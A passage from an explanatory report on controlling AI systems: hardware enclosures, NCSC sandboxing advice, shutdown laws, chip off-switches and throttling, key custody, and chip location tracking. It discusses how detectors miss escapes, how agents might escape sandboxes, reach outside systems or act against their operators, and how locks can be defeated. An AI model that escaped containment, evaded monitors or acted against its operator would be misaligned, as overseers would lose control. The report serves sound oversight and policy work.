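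Guillotine's hardware still relies on a detector to identify misbehaviour by the model. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and place it inside the trusted base. They suggest several kinds, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and methods that monitor or alter its internal calculations. The hardware can give the detector access to everything and enforce its output whatever the model does. If the detector classifies an attack as ordinary work, the model stays at the standard level, and the administrators may never learn of the attack.

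Guillotine is a proposed design that covers only models that have finished training, and the paper describes no working prototype. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that they have to speculate about harms from AI systems that did not exist when they wrote, and that the design would make models more expensive to run. They want governments to require it for the most dangerous models, have inspectors visit data centres to check the enclosures and kill switches, and give companies that comply some protection from lawsuits.

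### Disconnecting the agent

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026. As Turner details in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the centre wants every agent to run in a sandbox. For particularly high-risk activities, it says the most robust approach is an isolated environment with no network connection, with tools and information downloaded in advance.

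The advice grades isolation in two ways:

| | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Unrestricted access | No outside access, with the model hosted locally |
| Computer | Agent runs beside other work without isolation | Agent has dedicated hardware |

The strongest level of network isolation leaves no connection to the outside world, so nobody has to detect forbidden messages. A person can then check that the agent cannot contact the internet mainly by inspecting cables and radio equipment. This is about as close as an AI safeguard gets to the conveyor's fuse.

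An agent cut off from outside networks loses much of its usefulness. It can't look up a new error message or order a spare part, and its owner has to buy enough computing power to run the model on site. Its results also have to leave the isolated system eventually. If the agent writes a program that engineers then install on a connected server, the engineers' review of that program becomes the safeguard.

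For agents that need a network, the NCSC recommends blocking all connections except those on an approved list. It also suggests giving agents short-lived credentials, or having a gateway add the credentials to requests so that the agent never holds them and could not take them along if it escaped its sandbox. Companies may want to begin experiments during office hours, when more people are around to notice problems.

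Because sandboxes can fail, the advice is to use several layers, check regularly how they are set up, and not rely only on the safeguards that come with a model. If something goes wrong, the organisation should be able to "pull the plug" on the agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as stopping its program. A gateway such as Sentry could do part of this, but so could a person with access to the network switch.

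An organisation can also decide not to use an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, suggests simplifying repetitive tasks or eliminating those of little value, which may carry less risk than automating them with an agent.

### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The owners of Sizewell B had to make one before they could run the reactor. AI companies have begun to consider safety cases too, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a paper on safety cases for AI training. Training needs its own safety case because the model changes during training, so a sandbox that contained an earlier version may not contain a later one.

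Evidence for containment has to show at least two things, that a gateway cuts off an agent when ordered to and that it recognises a real escape. If engineers order the gateway to cut off an agent 3,000 times and it succeeds every time, the arithmetic used for reactor trips lets them be 95% confident that it fails no more than about once in 1,000 orders. The test provides no evidence about whether the gateway would recognise a real escape, because the engineers gave every order themselves.

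Detection is much harder to test than the cut-off. Engineers can stage escapes and count how many the monitor detects, but a capable agent may try something they didn't think of. If the monitor detects 95% of staged escapes and the cut-off works 99.9% of the time, about 5% of these escapes succeed, nearly all because the monitor missed them. Making the cut-off ten times more reliable would barely change that figure. For now, spending money on better detection, or on removing connections so that there is less to detect, would probably reduce the risk more than spending it on a better cut-off.

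### A service with no single plug

American politicians have also taken up the emergency stop in two bills of 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Emergency Button Act, whose names suggest a single device. Critics object that a large AI service has no single switch that turns it off. It may run in 20 buildings in several countries, with software that sends users to another site whenever one stops responding. The software is meant to keep the service running after a fire or a power failure, but it would respond the same way to an emergency shutdown of one building, and the other 19 would take over its work.

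RAND, an American research institute, replies that cutting off a single building is easy. Both points are right, but they concern different emergencies. When a company trains or tests a model at one site, the people in charge know where it is, and disconnecting that building could contain it. They would have to act before the model reached other companies' systems, as the agents in the July incident did. Once a model serves customers from many places, a shutdown command must reach every site and also turn off the software that restarts the service elsewhere.

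A shutdown law therefore has to require more than a switch. It must give someone the authority to order the stop and make the company keep an up-to-date list of every place where the model runs. Customers who depend on the service also need a way to carry on without it. For example, a shutdown could harm a hospital that uses the service to sort emergency calls, so the hospital should have a simpler system ready.

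A company could also rehearse by shutting down one site each month and measuring how long it takes for all of the model's activity to stop. These measures would not stop a stolen copy of the model running in a building missing from the company's list, unless the chips there needed renewed permission to keep working.

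## Off-switches and speed limits built into AI chips

If AI chips needed renewed permission to keep working, a regulator could stop a stolen model running on them without knowing where they were. No company is known to sell such a chip, though engineers have published several designs. The US Congress is close to passing a milder measure that would help officials find out which country a chip is in.

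Every copy of a model needs a processor to run, and the largest models need thousands of specialised ones, so whoever controls the chips has some control over every copy. A circuit built into the chip also cannot be changed by any program.

### A smuggler and a disobedient agent

Suppose a smuggler moves 10,000 chips to a secret data centre and trains a model there. He can disconnect the chips from the internet, open them up, and spend months working on them. Now suppose a bank runs an AI agent on chips it bought legally, and the agent starts acting against the bank. The agent can't touch the chips, but it may control all the software on the server. The bank's staff would stop it if they knew what it was doing.

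A chip that runs only with a licence works against a smuggler, because the regulator won't give him one. It does little against an autonomous agent running on a bank's chips, which have valid licences and probably renew them automatically. Ma and Forzani criticise licensing and export controls generally for this reason, since both assume the danger is an unauthorised person. They propose a circuit that slows the chip on command, which would work better in the bank's case, but a smuggler would block the command.

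### Petrie's off-switch

James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, designed a lock for the smuggler's case. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as routing data left or right, and stops when its permission runs out:

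1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip can't compute anything useful.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a private key and returns the result, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
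5. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts.

A public key can check signatures but can't produce them, so an attacker could read every transistor on the chip without learning how to sign a valid licence.

The random number stops owners from using a licence twice. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 trillion licences. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any of them is about 1 in 10²⁶. Petrie's licence total is ten times too high, but this makes no practical difference.

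The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. He concedes that fitting in so many could complicate the chip's layout, and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

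Petrie chose licences that expire, rather than an "off" signal, because the signal might never reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building. With his design, a smuggler who isolates the chips from the outside world also blocks new licences.

### A stop that takes days

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate data centres. But chips would then keep running after the authoriser stops renewing licences. If licences last seven days and chips renew at different times, the average chip runs for another three and a half days and the last one for a week. OpenAI, by comparison, gives its staff 30 minutes to pause suspicious activity.

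The delay could be even longer, because the allowance is measured in operations instead of time. An owner who ran a chip at a tenth of its capacity might make a seven-day allowance last 70 days, provided the power stayed on.

Cutting the power resets the allowance to zero, so someone can stop the chips in a known data centre immediately by switching them off, and the authoriser can keep them off by refusing new licences. If the data centre is hidden, the authoriser has to wait for the existing licences to run out. Licences lasting an hour would shorten the wait, but then an hour's breakdown at the authoriser would halt every chip that relied on it.

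### Slowing a chip down

The throttling design that Ma and Forzani published with two Princeton colleagues in July 2026 acts much faster. It limits how quickly a GPU can move data from memory to its arithmetic circuits.

Three of its four limits apply to the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. The chip can shrink the cache, delay requests to it, or limit how often it responds. The fourth limit reduces how many requests the fast memory inside each core can handle at once. The engineers simulated an Nvidia A100 with each resource cut to an eighth, or with the delay made eight times longer:

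| Limit | Speed lost while reading the prompt | Speed lost while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer requests to each core's memory | 63% | 17% |

A language model reads its whole prompt at once and keeps reusing the same data, so this stage slows down when the cache is too small to hold that data. The model then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. It does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so it spends most of this stage waiting for data from memory.

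No single limit slows both phases by 80%. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds of reading and 90 seconds of writing. A phase that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long, so shrinking the cache lengthens the task from 100 seconds to about 143, while lengthening the delay brings it to 460. An operator who doesn't know what the model will do next should use both limits.

Each limit needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, and the chip can switch it on within one clock cycle. When the engineers applied limits during the reading phase, the slowdown settled after 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives a figure of about 50 milliseconds, which is roughly a thousand times too long.

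Slowing a model makes most sense when nobody is sure it's doing anything wrong. When most alarms are false, running an agent at a fifth of its speed while someone investigates is much less disruptive than stopping it every time. The memory limits also had a smaller effect on most of the six other kinds of program the engineers tested, whereas turning off cores slowed nearly everything.

But a slow agent can still send a stolen password, and an agent with access to five times as many chips could regain much of the lost speed. The simulations covered only trained models answering prompts, so they don't show how well the limits would slow training.

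Ma and Forzani leave detection to other researchers but suggest that the trigger could be a signed command from a trusted authority or a detector on the chip, which would require a better understanding of what goes on inside models. If an agent or a person blocks the command, the chip keeps running at full speed. Petrie's chip does not keep running at full speed when it loses contact. A designer could combine the two ideas in a chip that runs slowly unless it has recently received permission to run fast.

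Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip. This is reasonable for the bank's agent, which has only software to work with, but not for a smuggler with a laboratory.

### Licensing through firmware

Before proposing new circuits, Petrie suggested enforcing usage licences through firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), a licence is a small signed file that allows one named chip a certain number of clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an A100 about eight days. The firmware records each licence in permanent memory so that the owner can't reuse it, counts down the cycles, and halts the chip at zero.

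The main advantage was that an update could add this to chips already in use. Petrie estimated that programmers could finish a robust version in about six months, whereas new hardware would take two to four years. Nvidia's documents suggested that the H100 had the necessary protections: it runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it can refuse older versions.

Firmware is easier to defeat than thousands of separate circuits. If the manufacturer signs a flawed version, owners can keep exploiting the flaw by never installing the fix. Software restrictions can also fail easily. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and a few weeks later it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

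Owners could also stockpile licences and keep running their chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposed that the regulator issue more licences only after each chip reported which ones it had used. His later design makes stockpiling harder, because each licence works only for a random number that the block has just generated.

### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a more adaptable scheme called FlexHEG. It puts an AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt, record, or block it according to a set of rules.

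For example, a treaty might limit the computation used in any one training run. A security block counts only its own chip's operations, so its count wouldn't show whether 10,000 chips were training one large model or 10,000 small ones. Guarantee processors could exchange signed records to calculate the total for each run, and give that total to an inspector without revealing the company's data.

This flexibility makes the trusted base larger. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists several requirements for a guarantee processor, including a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers, and resistance to attacks that get through the enclosure. The processor also runs firmware, which could have bugs, and somebody must have authority to change the rules. FlexHEG is therefore closer to hardware-software co-design than to a fixed circuit such as a fuse. An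 off-switch with fixed circuits has fewer ways to fail, but its designers have to choose its rule years before the chip goes on sale.

Neither design exists as a working chip, and the throttling circuits exist only in simulation. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that mechanisms built into chips were at "low technological readiness" and had no functional prototypes. It adds that the H100 already counts its arithmetic operations and memory accesses, so engineers could build on existing counters.

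### Breaking the lock

Someone who owns a chip can attack it physically. A focused ion beam can cut or add tiny connections, and a laser or a sudden change in voltage can make a circuit skip a check. Petrie proposes putting so many blocks on each chip that an attacker would have to succeed thousands of times without breaking it.

Suppose an attacker has to disable all 10,000 blocks and manages each one cleanly 99.9% of the time. The chance of unlocking the chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99% per block, it rises to 37%. The protection therefore depends heavily on how good the attacker's tools are. Petrie notes that the smallest features on modern AI chips are finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. He would also put the security circuits right beside the useful ones, so that a slip ruins the chip.

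He mainly wants to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, which may not pay for thousands of precise edits. A government is more dangerous because it may help design or manufacture the chip and may know unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they all share one design, a single flaw could unlock every block at once. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip. Some would use different kinds of cryptography, and others would use none, relying instead on a long list of secret bits that the authoriser also holds. Inspectors would have to check that no path through the chip bypasses the blocks, and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

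### Who holds the keys

The authoriser's private keys are an easier target than the chips. A thief who copies the keys can write unlimited licences. The manufacturer can't replace the matching public keys in chips it has already sold, because those keys are part of the circuits. If someone destroys every copy of the private keys, all the chips stop permanently once their allowances run out.

Petrie suggests backups in several places, secure devices for storing the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips. He would also require several parties to approve each licence. The table shows the effect if each of five parties has a 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 5% chance of losing it, all independently:

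| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can write licences | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures almost rules out theft, but makes an accidental shutdown quite likely. It also lets any one of the five parties halt every chip on purpose by refusing to sign. If the parties were five governments, a dispute between two of them could shut down data centres in all five countries. Requiring three signatures is a better compromise, though three allied governments could still cut off the other two.

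Petrie doesn't say who the authoriser should be. He mentions national regulators and groups of countries with an international agreement, and in 2024 he argued that chip manufacturers shouldn't decide because they have a conflict of interest. This question matters more than most of the technical ones, because a hospital outside the United States would have good reason to avoid chips that an American official could turn off, however well engineers protected the keys.

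Nvidia made a similar case in 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its processors. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company said its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. It argued against both, mainly because a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since foreign customers who distrusted its chips might buy from someone else.

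Petrie's design partly addresses the argument about hackers. Someone who steals the keys can unlock chips but can't turn off anyone else's. To do that, an attacker has to stop licences from arriving. But Nvidia was right that a switch creates a new way for many systems to fail together. If licences last three days, a three-day attack on the licensing service could halt every chip that depends on it, including those in companies that otherwise have nothing in common.

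### Chips already sold

Circuits built into new chips can't control older ones, and firmware updates can add controls to only some of those. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that current hardware lacks licensing and location checks, and that nobody can add them to chips without suitable firmware. This gap lasts as long as people use the old chips. Someone could also exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing by combining a modest number of registered chips with unregistered older ones.

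The gap would shrink fairly quickly in relative terms. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked ones would provide half of the total after 10 months, a quarter after 20, and an eighth after 30. But they would be as capable as before, so a model that was dangerous to train in 2026 could still be trained on unlocked chips from that year.

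Smuggling adds to the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an American case from 2025 in which one network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The paper favours FlexHEG, but lists older hardware and the protection of civil liberties among the difficulties governments would have to deal with first.

### What a chip can't tell

The same additions and multiplications on a chip can help design a medicine or a poison, so even a perfect lock on the chip depends on someone outside it to decide which work to allow.

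Limits on the amount of computation are a weak safeguard against some dangerous work, because it needs very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A limit low enough to prevent this would also stop people from using their chips.

Petrie suggests that future licences could cover only particular models or approved tasks. A chip could then refuse to run a model that a regulator had never examined, or one that someone had altered after approval. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it still depends on the examiners' judgement. If they approve an agent that later acts against its operator, the chip will still run it because the licence is valid.

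### Finding chips without disabling them

Checking a chip's location requires much less of the hardware. In the method Transformer describes, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity. The server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away.

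Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Malaysia. If a smuggler takes the chip to Hainan, in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, the reply will take at least 13 milliseconds. The smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so he can only make the chip seem further away. To cheat, he would have to copy the chip's secret key into a machine that stays in Malaysia, or take the chip offline, in which case its owner would have to explain why it stopped replying.

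The method is cheap compared with redesigning a chip. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to identify a building.

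Nvidia has changed its position on chip tracking considerably. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the proposed tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing.

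On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out, has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. The policy helps Nvidia find chips, so it doesn't contradict the company's earlier stand against switches that disable them.

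### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

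The Act lets the Commerce Department choose a safeguard other than timed messages or a new circuit. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that a company warned of an inspection can rearrange its chips before the inspectors arrive. She is right that surprise visits would be much more useful. The department could still choose timed messages, which are the cheapest option and the hardest to evade, according to the Argentine outlet Infobae.

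The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the Act would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. The Act wouldn't let anyone turn those chips off, so if a chip goes missing from Malaysia and turns up in China, officials can investigate the buyer and refuse future sales, but the chip will keep working.

*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, proposing new chips that work only while they can prove their location. The location check would then act as an off-switch, with the same problems over keys and authority as Petrie's design. Foster plans a similar bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to have an operating licence and to verify it before connecting.
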